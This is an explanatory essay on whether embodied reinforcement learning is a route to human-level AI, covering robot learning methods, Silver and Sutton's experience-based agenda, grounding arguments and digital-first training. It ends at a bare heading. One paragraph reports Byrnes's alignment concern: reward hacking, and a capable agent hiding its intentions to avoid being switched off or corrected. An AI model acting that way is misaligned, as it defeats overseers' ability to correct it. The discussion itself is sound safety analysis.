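# Embodied reinforcement learning as a route to human-level and superhuman AI, and what robot learning benchmarks show

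## How robots learn, and what the question asks

Embodied reinforcement learning trains robots by trial and error. A robot, physical or simulated, attempts a task, receives a score, and adjusts its behaviour so that later attempts score higher. The best-known AI systems, by contrast, have no body and learn mostly from text, images and code that people produced. Some researchers, including the reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton, expect AI to move beyond this human-produced data by learning from its own experience. Robots acting in many environments could provide some of that experience. Other researchers expect general ability to come from digital training and to reach robots afterwards. The goal is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition, and part of the disagreement about robots is over what the term means.

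For much of the history of robotics, robots did not learn. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source software library, describes the older approach, in which engineers wrote explicit models of the arm's geometry and of physical contact, and chained together separate modules for perception, planning and control. This can work well on a factory line, where little changes, but in a house the models' simplified physics fits poorly and errors in one module carry into the next. Robot learning replaces these models and modules with a policy, a learned rule (usually a neural network) that maps what the robot senses to its next action. Researchers train policies mainly by reinforcement learning (RL) and by imitation.

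### A gripper and a cup

A robot arm with a two-fingered gripper might have to pick up a cup from a table. Perhaps ten times a second, the policy receives an observation, which consists of a camera image and the current angles of the arm's joints. It then outputs an action, such as "move one centimetre left" or "close the fingers". A reward, which is a single number, follows each action. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 when the cup leaves the table, which ends the attempt, and 0 at every other step.

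A robot observes only part of the scene. A camera does not show the cup's weight, the friction of its glaze, or whatever the gripper hides. *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, a survey by Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026), therefore distinguishes the true state of the world from what the robot observes. It defines the policy as a probability distribution over actions, given the task and the history of observations and actions. The history matters because earlier events, such as a finger slipping, can provide evidence about properties the camera does not show, such as friction.

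RL searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^{2} r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T} r_T\right]$$

Here π is the policy and J(π) is its expected return. A rollout, one complete attempt at the task, runs from step 0 to step T, and r_t is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and multiplying each reward by γ to the power t makes later rewards count for less. The sum adds up the discounted rewards of one attempt. 𝔼 is the average of this sum over all the attempts the policy might produce, which vary because the cup is not always in the same place and the fingers sometimes slip.

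With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a lift at step 50 is worth about 0.61 and a lift at step 200 about 0.13. Suppose a quick policy lifts the cup at step 50 in half of its attempts, and a careful one lifts it at step 200 in nine attempts out of ten. The quick policy has an expected return of 0.30 and the careful one 0.12, so RL would favour the policy that fails half the time. With γ at 0.999, the careful policy has the higher return, at 0.74 against 0.48. The people who set the reward and the discount therefore decide what counts as good behaviour. Training maximises expected return, which is not quite the same as the success rate that robotics papers report.

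The formula defines the goal but not how to reach it. A gripper that starts by moving at random may never lift the cup. Every attempt then scores 0, and the robot has nothing to learn from. Engineers can add partial rewards, such as for moving the fingers closer to the cup, but a policy may then score well by hovering beside the cup without lifting it. Cadene and colleagues describe hand-crafted rewards as brittle and suggest replacing them with classifiers trained to recognize success.

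Many methods also train a second network, the critic, to estimate the return that will follow from a given action in a given situation. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) use a standard rule, training the critic's estimate for the present step towards the reward just received plus γ times its estimate for the next step. Over many attempts, the critic learns to give higher estimates to the grip that precedes a successful lift, and then to the approach before the grip. It can then rank candidate actions so that the robot executes the one with the highest estimate, or it can guide changes to the policy itself.

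RL also differs from most machine learning in where its data come from. Mehta and colleagues point out that the policy and the environment together determine which attempts occur, so every change to the policy changes the data. In online RL the policy keeps making new attempts, while in offline RL it learns from a fixed record, which another policy may have produced.

### Learning by copying

Imitation learning needs no reward. A person shows the robot how to lift the cup, and training adjusts the policy so that it gives high probability to the actions the person took. *RL²-VLA* (2026), a paper on improving robot models while they run, sets this objective beside the RL one. Leaving out the language instruction, it amounts to maximising

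$$\mathbb{E}_{(o,a^{*}) \sim D}\left[\log \pi(a^{*} \mid o)\right]$$

where D is the set of recorded demonstrations, o an observation and a* what the demonstrator did next. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents the plainest version, behaviour cloning, as ordinary supervised learning, with the expert's situation as input and the expert's action as the correct answer.

When a robot learns from demonstrations, nobody has to design a reward, and the robot does not have to make random movements near breakable objects. This approach can also require little data. Cadene and colleagues report that ACT, a small policy for single tasks, can perform well after as few as 50 demonstrations, although it needs retraining whenever the conditions change. Learning is harder when people demonstrate the same task differently. If some take a cup by the handle and others by the rim, the average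 of the two motions may grasp neither, so recent systems learn a distribution of possible actions.

The imitation objective measures how closely a policy matches the demonstrator's movements, not whether the robot lifted the cup. A policy can score well even if the robot closes its fingers a centimetre short of the cup. Imitation alone also doesn't reward a policy for finding a better grip than any the demonstrators used.

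The two methods can overlap. In filtered supervised fine-tuning, one of the techniques Korniak and colleagues test, the robot gathers experience by trial and error, then trains by imitating its own successful attempts.

### Where the experience comes from

A simulator is a program that uses explicit equations to compute what would happen to a robot and the things around it. *A Survey* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) names Gazebo and MuJoCo as examples. A simulated gripper can drop a million cups without breaking a real one, and the program can check automatically whether each lift succeeded. According to *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025), researchers commonly run RL in simulation first because it provides enough learning cycles and because feedback from real robots may be incomplete or delayed. However, simulators only approximate contact and friction, which matter a good deal for picking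 up cups.

Demonstrations on physical robots usually come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and the commands. In one common arrangement, the person moves a "leader" arm by hand and a "follower" arm copies its joint positions. The equipment has become affordable. Cadene and colleagues estimate that the parts cost about €225 for a simple SO-100 arm and about €21,000 for ALOHA, a more capable two-armed system.

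A world model is a neural network that has learned from data to predict what will happen next. It does a similar job to a simulator, but nobody has to write down the physics. Mehta and colleagues distinguish two kinds, which are easy to confuse in a demonstration video. Given the instruction "lift the cup", a language-conditioned model generates a plausible future in which the cup rises. An action-conditioned model predicts the result of a particular sequence of commands, including when the fingers miss the cup. Only an action-conditioned model can show a robot that its plan is bad. Training a policy inside such a model also reduces the number of real-world attempts it needs.

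A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has already learned to relate pictures to words, and train it further on robot recordings. *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to RT-2, a Google DeepMind system. RT-2 divided the range of possible movements into discrete steps and assigned each a token, the unit in which language models produce text, so the network could output a movement in the same way as a word. Many later VLAs instead produce continuous motion, by starting with random numbers and refining them over several passes into a trajectory.

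Given an instruction such as "pick up the cup", the network converts the instruction and the camera images into vectors of numbers, combines them, and outputs a short run of future actions, often called a chunk. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Vision-Language-Action in Robotics* that an action may specify either where the gripper should be or what each joint should do, as an absolute target or as a change from the present position. If the action specifies a gripper position, conventional software calculates the joint angles needed to reach it. Motor controllers move the joints to those angles, new images arrive, and the cycle repeats.

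### Demonstrations first, trial and error afterwards

Robot foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many robots and tasks. Most learn mainly from demonstrations. *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) describes most vision-language-action models (VLAs) as still relying mainly on supervised imitation, both in initial training and when adapting to new tasks. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) places reinforcement learning (RL) in post-training, when developers refine an existing model. Korniak and colleagues write that this refinement has mostly dealt with one task at a time.

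*VLAW* (2026) gives two reasons for this order. Standard RL needs a large number of attempts, so researchers have tested it on VLAs mainly in simulation. Many leading VLAs also generate actions by a method that does not yield an explicit probability for each action, which the usual RL algorithms require. Researchers have found ways around both problems, and neither looks like an obstacle in principle. But they help explain why the field built its largest models by imitation, despite its long interest in trial and error.

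"Robot learning works" and "embodied RL works" are therefore different claims. A robot that clears a table after training on thousands of teleoperated demonstrations is good evidence for the first but little evidence for the second. Like a chatbot, it learned from a record of human behaviour. If RL then makes it more reliable, only the improvement is due to RL, because the starting ability came from the demonstrators. Legged robots are better evidence for RL. *A roadmap for AI in robotics* counts walking, in four-legged and humanoid machines, among RL's notable successes.

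### Necessary, sufficient or useful

Claims about robots and human-level AI also differ in strength. The claim may be that AI cannot reach human level without robot experience, that enough robot experience would get it there, or only that robot experience is useful extra data. Authors often switch between these claims without saying so.

The claim that general intelligence requires a body is common in surveys of robotics. Long and colleagues call robotics an essential part of the path to general intelligence. Wang and Sun (2025) go further in *Toward Embodied AGI*, writing that embodied AI is widely recognised as either an essential route to AGI or part of what AGI means. They cite the role of the body in human thinking. This seems to overstate the agreement, since many AI researchers work with definitions that leave the body out. People do develop their intelligence in bodies, but that shows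 only that this route exists, not that it is the only one, and a single bodiless system at human level would refute the claim that a body is necessary.

Liang and colleagues come close to the sufficiency claim when they attribute to the field of embodied AI the belief that "true intelligence emerges from the interactions of an agent with its environment". But the agents in their survey run on large models that learned from internet text and images before they controlled any robot, which makes sufficiency hard to test with current systems. When a VLA copes with an unfamiliar object, the reason may be its robot training or its earlier training on internet data. A clean test would need a system that learned from robot experience alone.

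Usefulness is the most modest of the three claims and the easiest to establish. The obvious test is to train two models on the same digital data, give one of them robot experience as well, and compare them on tasks of interest. Even if the robot experience clearly helped, the money spent on robots might have achieved more if spent on computation or more digital data. The result also would not support the claim that robot experience is necessary.

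All three claims are also ambiguous about what "robot experience" covers. It could include teleoperated demonstrations, which involve no trial and error by the policy, or trial and error with a simulated arm, which involves no physical contact. The view that AI needs a body therefore does not imply that it needs RL, since a robot can also learn from demonstrations.

### Whether physical work counts

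How plausible it is that human-level AI requires embodied reinforcement learning depends heavily on what human-level AI has to do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, defines high-level machine intelligence as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", apart from tasks such as jury service where being human is itself the advantage. Plumbing and nursing are tasks, so human-level AI on this definition needs robots that can do them better and more cheaply than people.

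The definition requires the finished system to control machines in the physical world, but it does not specify where the system must learn to do so. In principle, a model could learn nearly everything from text, video and simulation, and then need only a brief adaptation to its robot arms. Whether that is realistic has to be tested by experiment.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by cognitive ability, as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth of its mental skills and its depth in each. The paper divides cognition into ten domains, from mathematics to auditory processing, weights each at 10 per cent, and deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch. The test still covers knowledge of the physical world. One sample question is what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete,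 which a system can answer without ever having dropped anything. Whether AGI in this sense requires robots is an entirely empirical question, and the answer depends on whether handling bottles teaches something that reading about them does not.

In the same paper, GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, scored 57 per cent overall but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Advocates of learning by experience can fairly point to that gap, but the experience need not be physical. An assistant that remembered its own office work might close the gap without a body.

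Some authors object to definitions of human-level AI that leave out physical tasks. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) calls this choice value-laden because it ranks mental tasks above physical ones, and observes that physical tasks seem no harder to specify for a test. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) similarly objects to a definition by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which mentions only cognitive tasks and so seems to exclude walking. "Superhuman" is also ambiguous, since it can mean better than the best people at most tasks or at one narrow skill. For example, a robot could pick up cups better than any person without being any closer to human-level AI, whether or not the definition includes physical tasks.

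## The arguments for learning from physical experience

Two independent arguments lead people to expect human-level AI from systems that learn by doing. The first is that AI cannot overtake people by copying them, so it needs data from its own experience. The second is that a system without a body does not know what its words refer to. The argument about data has little to do with robots, and it has recently attracted large investments.

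### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), make the argument about data. It rests on three premises:

1. Human data is running out, and it caps ability. Developers have already used most of the data good enough to improve a strong system, or soon will, and imitation alone is unlikely to take AI far beyond what people know.
2. Data from an agent's own interaction improves as the agent does. (An agent is any system that acts in pursuit of a goal.) A stronger agent gets further, and so meets situations that have more to teach it.
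3. Rewards that measure results in the world remove the ceiling set by human judges. An agent that learns to please an expert cannot discover a strategy that the expert undervalues.

If these premises hold, agents that learn mainly from experience should eventually surpass every human in many domains, as Silver and Sutton predict.

Running out of data and hitting a ceiling are different problems. A shortage would slow progress even if human writing had more to teach, while a ceiling would remain even with endless data, because human writing does not include proofs that nobody has found. (A model might still find some of them by combining things that no single person has read.) Silver and Sutton also write that progress from supervised learning on human data is "demonstrably slowing". Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an article about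 researchers who doubt that larger language models will lead to superintelligence, reports little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Both claims could be true, because developers now also train language models by RL on specific tasks, so the recent gains need not come from human data.

The main example of data that improves with the agent is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated a hundred million more by RL, using a proof-checking program to identify valid attempts, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. As it improved, it could prove harder theorems, so it did not run out of things to learn.

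A chess program that plays against itself gets a stronger opponent as it improves, but physical tasks do not always get harder as a robot gets better at them. A robot that can already lift every cup on the table learns little from lifting them again. To keep learning, it needs somebody to supply new objects, rooms and tasks, or surroundings rich enough that it encounters them without help. The premise therefore holds only while the robot can still learn something new from its environment, so the argument depends heavily on the variety of training environments.

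Silver and Sutton call a reward grounded when it measures what an action led to. For example, an expert can score a cake recipe before anyone bakes it, or someone can eat the cake and report whether it was good. Both scores come from a person, but only the second is grounded. Their other examples include resting heart rate for a health assistant and exam results for a language tutor. Robots should be well suited to grounded rewards, since a sensor can check whether a cup has left the table. But no comparable sensor exists for many household goals, such as a tidy room. People also still decide which measurements count. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that combines measurements into one reward, such as heart rate, sleep and step count for a user who wants to get fitter, and adjusts the combination when the user is dissatisfied.

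### How much of this concerns robots

Most of Silver and Sutton's examples are digital. They describe assistants that read data from a wearable device, tutors that follow a student for years, and agents that run code or use a computer through its ordinary screen and controls. They include physical equipment when they imagine a scientific agent that monitors environmental sensors, operates a telescope remotely or controls a robotic arm in a laboratory. Their definition of "experience" includes running a program and reading the error message, so an argument for learning from experience does not by itself show that AI should learn through robots.

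Silver and Sutton come closest to arguing that AI needs the physical world when they discuss inherited mistakes. An AI that had learned to reason from human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one that had learned 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by testing hypotheses with experiments. Without such testing, Silver and Sutton write, an agent becomes an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge. This seems right about science, at least for questions that existing data cannot answer. But it shows only that AI needs the results of experiments. Technicians could run those experiments and report the results, so an AI could overturn a theory in chemistry without learning to handle lab equipment.

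Silver and Sutton also concede that RL has stalled before. RL programs matched or beat people at Go, poker and the video game StarCraft II, and learned to manipulate a Rubik's cube with a robot hand. But they say these agents did not get from simulation to reality, by which they mean from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. This gap is wider than the sim-to-real gap in robotics. The Rubik's cube policy was trained in simulation and worked on a physical hand, so it had crossed the robotics gap for one task. Language models could handle a broader range of tasks, and most of the field moved to them. Silver and Sutton think RL agents can now cross the wider gap because they can operate computers and because RL has started to work for open-ended reasoning. Both reasons come from digital work rather than progress in robotics.

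### Reward is enough

The chapter builds on an older and bolder claim. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve to maximise the reward of an agent acting in its environment. One of their examples is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To do well, it has to tell clean dishes from dirty ones, handle them, remember where they go, and perhaps persuade children to make less mess. The robot would acquire vision, memory and social skill without a separate goal for each, because they all help to keep the kitchen clean.

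The 2025 chapter says more cautiously that a single reward *may* be sufficient for broad intelligence if an agent optimises it very effectively. A footnote allows the environment to include people and the reward to include their feedback, so a chatbot that learns from its users' ratings fits the hypothesis as well as the kitchen robot does. The hypothesis is about what drives learning and does not favour robots over other agents.

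Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that a scalar, or single number, cannot properly represent an agent with several competing aims, such as cleaning quickly and not breaking plates. They would give the agent a list of numbers, one for each aim. Combining speed and breakages into a weighted total fixes the trade-off before training, so if the owner later buys more expensive plates, an agent that learned only the total may have to learn again. An agent with separate estimates for speed and breakages could change the weights instead. This seems a good reason to build agents differently, but a weaker reason to doubt that intelligence can come from maximising a single reward, since an agent with a fixed trade-off may still become very capable.

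A mathematical objection is that the usual kind of reward, which depends only on the present situation and action, cannot express some tasks. David Abel and colleagues, including Singh and Precup from the original paper, showed this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). Suppose a robot passes a series of junctions and should turn left every time or right every time, but never mix the two. If "always left" and "always right" both earn the highest possible return, then left and right must be equally good at every junction, so any mixture of turns also earns the highest return. A reward that also depends on the robot's earlier turns solves the problem. The result limits one common form of reward, and probably matters less for the larger claim about intelligence.

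The more serious difficulty for robotics is the amount of experience an agent would need. Silver and his co-authors offered no guarantee about how quickly an agent would learn, and they accepted that the abilities it gains depend on its environment. Squirrels, another of their examples, have been under pressure to find food for millions of years and have become very good at climbing and hiding nuts, but they have not developed the ability to do mathematics. "Reward is enough" could be true given unlimited time and a sufficiently demanding world, and still be of little use to someone with a hundred robots and a ten-year budget.

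Byrnes (2025), in *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that agents could become superhuman through experience, but argues that nobody knows how to write a reward that would make such an agent safe. The reward may encourage the wrong behaviour, as when a boat in a racing game collected points by spinning in circles instead of following the course. The agent also plans using estimates from its critic network, which may be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Programmers can usually switch an agent off and correct its reward, but an agent that plans well enough would foresee this and might hide its intentions. Silver and Sutton hope that user feedback will correct a bad reward step by step, though they say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment. Byrnes replies that choosing among rewards doesn't help if all the available ones lead to dangerous behaviour,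 although he thinks a solution probably exists. Silver and Sutton also warn that people will have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods, and that agents with non-human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They add that physical trials take time, which may slow AI's improvement of itself. The delay would be much smaller for an agent that learned mostly in simulation.

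### Simulated worlds or the real one

Silver and Sutton have since started separate companies that differ on where experience should come from. Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion and intends to reach superintelligence by RL. Huang and Lin, writing for Sequoia, one of the lead investors, say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own experience, from basic motor skills to scientific breakthroughs, without pre-training or imitation. It would learn in "a world built to teach it", meaning a simulation.

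Silver's plan to start from nothing is more radical than the 2025 chapter, which describes building on today's foundations and whose example, AlphaProof, began with human proofs. His reason seems to be partly scientific. In a talk at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, reported by Physics World, he said that giving AI the knowledge people already have leaves open the deepest question, how it can learn to solve problems for itself. If the plan worked, it would come close to the clean test that today's robot models cannot provide, since none of a superlearner's ability would come from human data, but it would test only learning from simulated experience.

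So far there is little to judge beyond an investor's announcement. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives a 33 per cent chance that Ineffable's first result will be in games or simulated environments, 18 per cent for mathematics, 10 per cent for software agents, and 23 per cent for no result by the end of 2028. It gives robotics only 5 per cent because it thinks work with hardware moves too slowly. The team's background also suggests games or simulation rather than robotics. Four of the six new "cofounders" in Kahn's report came from DeepMind, and three of them worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II at the level of the best humans.

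In July 2026, Rich Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed launched Oak Lab, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. The lab wants to build agents that keep learning while they operate, whereas most current models train once on a fixed dataset. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, reports that its long-term target is an agent that runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

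The reasoning behind Oak Lab is the big world hypothesis, which Javed presented in a talk summarised in *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) by Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, where Sutton taught. He argued that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy even with unlimited data. For example, a kitchen with 100 objects, each either in a cupboard or out, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, or about 10³⁰. The agent that Oak Lab hopes to build would have a trillion (10¹²) parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. The count alone proves little, because a network can treat most of these arrangements alike, but the hypothesis is that even after all such shortcuts, the world is still too large for the agent to represent the best policy.

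If that is so, an agent should keep whatever knowledge is useful in its current environment and replace it when circumstances change. A household robot would learn the habits of one family and relearn when it moved to another. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines Sutton's proposed design, which is a form of RL with a learned world model. Every part of the design learns all the time. Each weight in the network has its own step size, which controls how far new data can change it, and the system learns these step sizes too. In principle, this lets some knowledge stay stable while other knowledge adapts quickly.

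Ordinary neural networks do this badly, and tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. Sutton considers this problem "totally curable", according to the introduction to Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason for caution. It formalizes the hypothesis by making the agent a small part of the world it is trying to predict, and uses this to build a test of how well a system keeps adapting. On this artificial problem, standard deep networks struggled to keep adapting, while simpler networks with only linear operations did better as they grew larger.

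The hypothesis also makes Sutton sceptical of simulators. In The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data is "a big mistake"*, he describes any simulation as "microscopic" compared with the real world, and says that nobody can produce synthetic data for other people's minds. Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024) share his picture of a small agent in a big world, but in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* they want a simulator that reproduces this mismatch in size, so that researchers can study how an agent should decide what to learn and what to discard.

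A simulator can leave out nearly everything and still contain what a task requires. A Go simulator needs no physics, and legged robots commonly learn to walk in simulation before they walk outside. Sutton's objection is strongest where success depends on details that no programmer thought to include, such as how a particular person will react to a robot in the bathroom. Ineffable could answer that simulation only needs to teach an agent how to learn, and that the agent can then learn the facts from the real world. Nobody has yet shown that this works at the scale Silver has in mind, and this is probably where the two companies most need evidence.

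Of the two positions, Sutton's looks closer to an argument for robots, because if simulators are too small, experience has to come from the real world. But an agent could also get real-world experience through a web browser or a stock exchange, so an argument for physical experience also needs a reason to think that the body itself matters.

### The argument from understanding

Around 1990, AI research relied largely on symbols and logical rules. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks made the influential argument that an intelligent system needs representations grounded in the physical world, so builders should connect it to the world through sensors and motors from the start. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that a robot may not need a central model of its surroundings, since it can look again. His group built robots from layers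 of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering. One of them, Herbert, roamed the laboratory's offices and collected empty drink cans.

Brooks also appealed to evolution. Life took billions of years to produce animals that could see and move well, then only a few million more to produce human reasoning. He inferred that reasoning and language must be fairly simple once an animal can perceive and act. He was arguing for giving AI systems bodies, not for having them learn by trial and error, since his group designed most of its robots' behaviours by hand.

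Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, described a related problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would find only more symbols in each definition, and would never learn what any of them refers to. Harnad's solution was to connect some basic symbols to the senses, through learned detectors that pick out horses or stripes in visual input. Other symbols can then be defined using these. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a sentence that a zebra is a striped horse, and will recognise the first zebra they see. The example supports grounding, but it also shows how much people can learn from language once a few words are grounded. Harnad's argument leaves open how many words need a direct connection to the senses.

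Developmental psychologists have added evidence from infants. In *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (2005), Linda Smith and Michael Gasser defend the embodiment hypothesis, which holds that intelligence emerges as an agent senses, moves and interacts with its environment. They discuss an experiment in which babies tried to get a toy out of a transparent box. Babies commonly reach straight for a toy they can see through the side of such a box, and hit the wall. Those who had played with clear containers at home looked for the opening instead. Play had taught them something about transparency that looking had not, which is good evidence that handling objects helps babies understand them. It doesn't show that language models need the same experience, because they can learn from vast numbers of written descriptions of glass, which babies can't read. Smith and Gasser also include learning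 a language among their six lessons for AI from babies, so even on their account, intelligence depends on more than physical experience.

Giuseppe Paolo and colleagues apply this tradition to language models in *A Call for Embodied AI* (2024). They present embodied AI as the next step towards AGI and contrast it with learning from fixed datasets. In their framework, an embodied agent needs perception, action, memory and learning. But a software agent that reads web pages, clicks links, remembers the results and learns from them has some version of all four, so the list does not by itself show that AGI needs robots.

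### Thinking without a body

The philosopher David Chalmers answers the argument from understanding in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023). He argues that a thinker with no senses is possible in principle. It could reason about mathematics, for example, although the range of its thoughts would be limited and it might never grasp what red looks like. He concludes that language models' lack of senses does not prove that they can't think, though he does not claim that they do. Since a body is, among other things, a way of sensing, the same reasoning counts against the claim that thought requires a body.

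Experiments on language models suggest that text carries more information about the physical world than the dictionary example implies. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used a linear formula to estimate the latitude and longitude of cities and landmarks from the internal activity of Llama 2, a Meta model trained on text. The model had no map images or physical experience to learn from, but the way people write about places reflects where those places are. Location is an easy case, though, because people write a great deal about where cities are and very little about how hard to squeeze a paper cup.

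Many current models also learn from images. A model that can pick out horses and stripes in photographs has something close to the detectors that Harnad asked for, and it acquired them without moving. But in *Language Writ Large*, a later paper on ChatGPT, Harnad still argues that language models lack a direct sensorimotor connection between words and the things they stand for. Part of this disagreement is about what "understanding" means, which better test scores will not settle. Human-level AI is usually defined by what a system can do, so the more relevant question is whether the missing connection makes models fail at tasks.

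Evidence from tasks that do not involve movement goes against the strong claim that ability must start with a body. AlphaProof reached medal standard in mathematics without one, and Transformer describes current language models as capable of many long, complicated tasks without human oversight. Brooks was right that perceiving and acting would be harder for machines than much of what people call reasoning. But he expected reasoning to come easily once robots could perceive and act well, and it came before they could.

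The argument for learning from experience remains strongest for physical skills. Transformer gives the example of driving. A teenager in Florida needs 50 supervised hours for a licence, while language models trained on a vast amount of writing about cars still cannot drive one. Waymo's driving system, which does learn from experience, has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The teenager has also spent some sixteen years seeing, moving and judging distances, though nobody drives 200 million miles in a lifetime. Reading about cars is evidently not enough to drive one. But Waymo's system became competent through far more experience than any person needs, so learning from experience does not by itself explain why people learn so quickly.

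## The argument that general ability comes from digital training first

Waymo's 200 million miles also support the argument for digital training, since all that experience produced a system that only drives. People who make this argument can accept that bodies teach something. They argue that text, code and other digital problems give an AI far more practice per day than robots can, so a system that learns from them should reach human level at thinking tasks first. It could then do much of the remaining robotics research itself.

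This view is compatible with most of what Silver and Sutton say about trial and error. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI* that the later stages of training language models, which often consist of artificial RL tasks, have started to use as much computing power as the initial training on human data, or more. These models therefore learn more and more from their own attempts, but on digital tasks.

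### The arithmetic of feedback

A robot that needs one minute for each attempt at a task can make at most 1,440 attempts a day. In practice it makes fewer, because somebody has to reset the objects after each attempt and parts such as grippers break. If each reset takes another minute and the robot works 80 per cent of the time, the total falls to 576.

Robot training can be compared with training a system to write short programs, which a computer checks by running tests. Each attempt starts from a clean file, so resets take no time. If writing and checking a program also takes one minute, and the developer runs 10,000 copies of the system in parallel, they make 14.4 million attempts a day, as many as 25,000 robots. If both systems succeed 1 per cent of the time, as they might early in training, one robot gets about six successes a day to learn from and the coding system gets 144,000.

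At the parts prices given earlier, a company could buy 25,000 simple arms for about €5.6 million or 25,000 two-armed ALOHA systems for about €525 million, before floor space, staff and repairs. Computing power costs money too, and the price of each attempt depends on the size of the model. But a developer can rent computers by the day and switch them from programming to mathematics overnight, which is hard to do with thousands of robot arms.

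This comparison depends on how long each task takes. If each digital task takes eight hours, the 10,000 copies make only 30,000 attempts a day, which 52 robots could match on their one-minute task. A robot learning an eight-hour job would slow down just as much. Attempts also differ in how much they teach. A failed program may produce little more than an error message, while a minute of video can show how the cup slid and where the fingers went wrong. A robot that learns to predict its camera images could therefore learn more from an attempt than whether it succeeded.

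The comparison also doesn't separate thinking from acting, because simulated robots can practise in parallel too. OpenAI's robot hand, which solved a Rubik's cube in 2019, learned from 13,000 years of cumulative experience, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* (2021). A thousand physical hands would have needed 13 years to collect as much. Speed is therefore a strong argument against learning on physical robots, but a much weaker one against learning in simulation.

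Digital training also has a feedback problem. Programs can check proofs and test software automatically, but none can reliably tell whether a business plan is good. More generally, Genewein and colleagues write that developers need feedback that is fast, covers general intelligence, and still works when the AI is better than its judges. They call this the "Evaluation Problem" and consider it unsolved. Anyone who expects training on mathematics and code to produce general ability has to assume either that skills learned on checkable tasks transfer to other tasks, or that AI can learn to judge those other tasks.

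### Letting AI do the robotics research

The second part of the argument is that a digital system capable of doing research could then speed up progress in robotics. Genewein and colleagues list robot bodies, chips and manufacturing processes among the designs that AI could improve. AI could also help write better simulators, and the supply of simulated data would then grow with computing power. Even AI researchers no better than human ones would probably speed up this work, since developers could run many copies of them at higher speed.

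Some of this had begun by late 2026 with systems that learned without robots. Genewein and colleagues write that AI already speeds up AI research somewhat, for example by making coding faster, and that programs such as AlphaEvolve have discovered new mathematical constructions and algorithms. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) says laboratories and investors are increasingly planning around the possibility that AI is beginning to improve itself. However, Genewein and colleagues also report fairly broad agreement that human-level AI will need additions to current methods, such as continual learning.

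How much AI could speed up robotics research depends on how much of the work is design and programming. If a project takes six months of design and programming and six months of waiting for robots to finish their trials, an AI that did the design and programming instantly would only halve the time. For a tenfold speedup, design and programming would have to take up 90 per cent of the project. An AI might also choose better experiments and so need fewer, but it would still have to wait for the ones it ran.

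Silver and Sutton make a related point in a list of possible safety benefits near the end of their chapter. Progress that relies on physical experience is limited by the time it takes to carry out actions and see their consequences. For example, drug trials cannot finish overnight, however quickly an AI designs the drug. Silver and Sutton suggest that this "may provide a natural brake" on AI self-improvement.

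The remark is reassuring about safety, but if physical experience is slow, a company in a hurry will use digital experience wherever it can. The slowness would also affect only those parts of self-improvement that need the physical world. An AI could improve its own training code without that delay until it needed new chips or the results of new experiments. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect physical experiments and chip manufacturing to dampen self-improvement, but they don't claim that these would stop it.

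### Moravec's paradox

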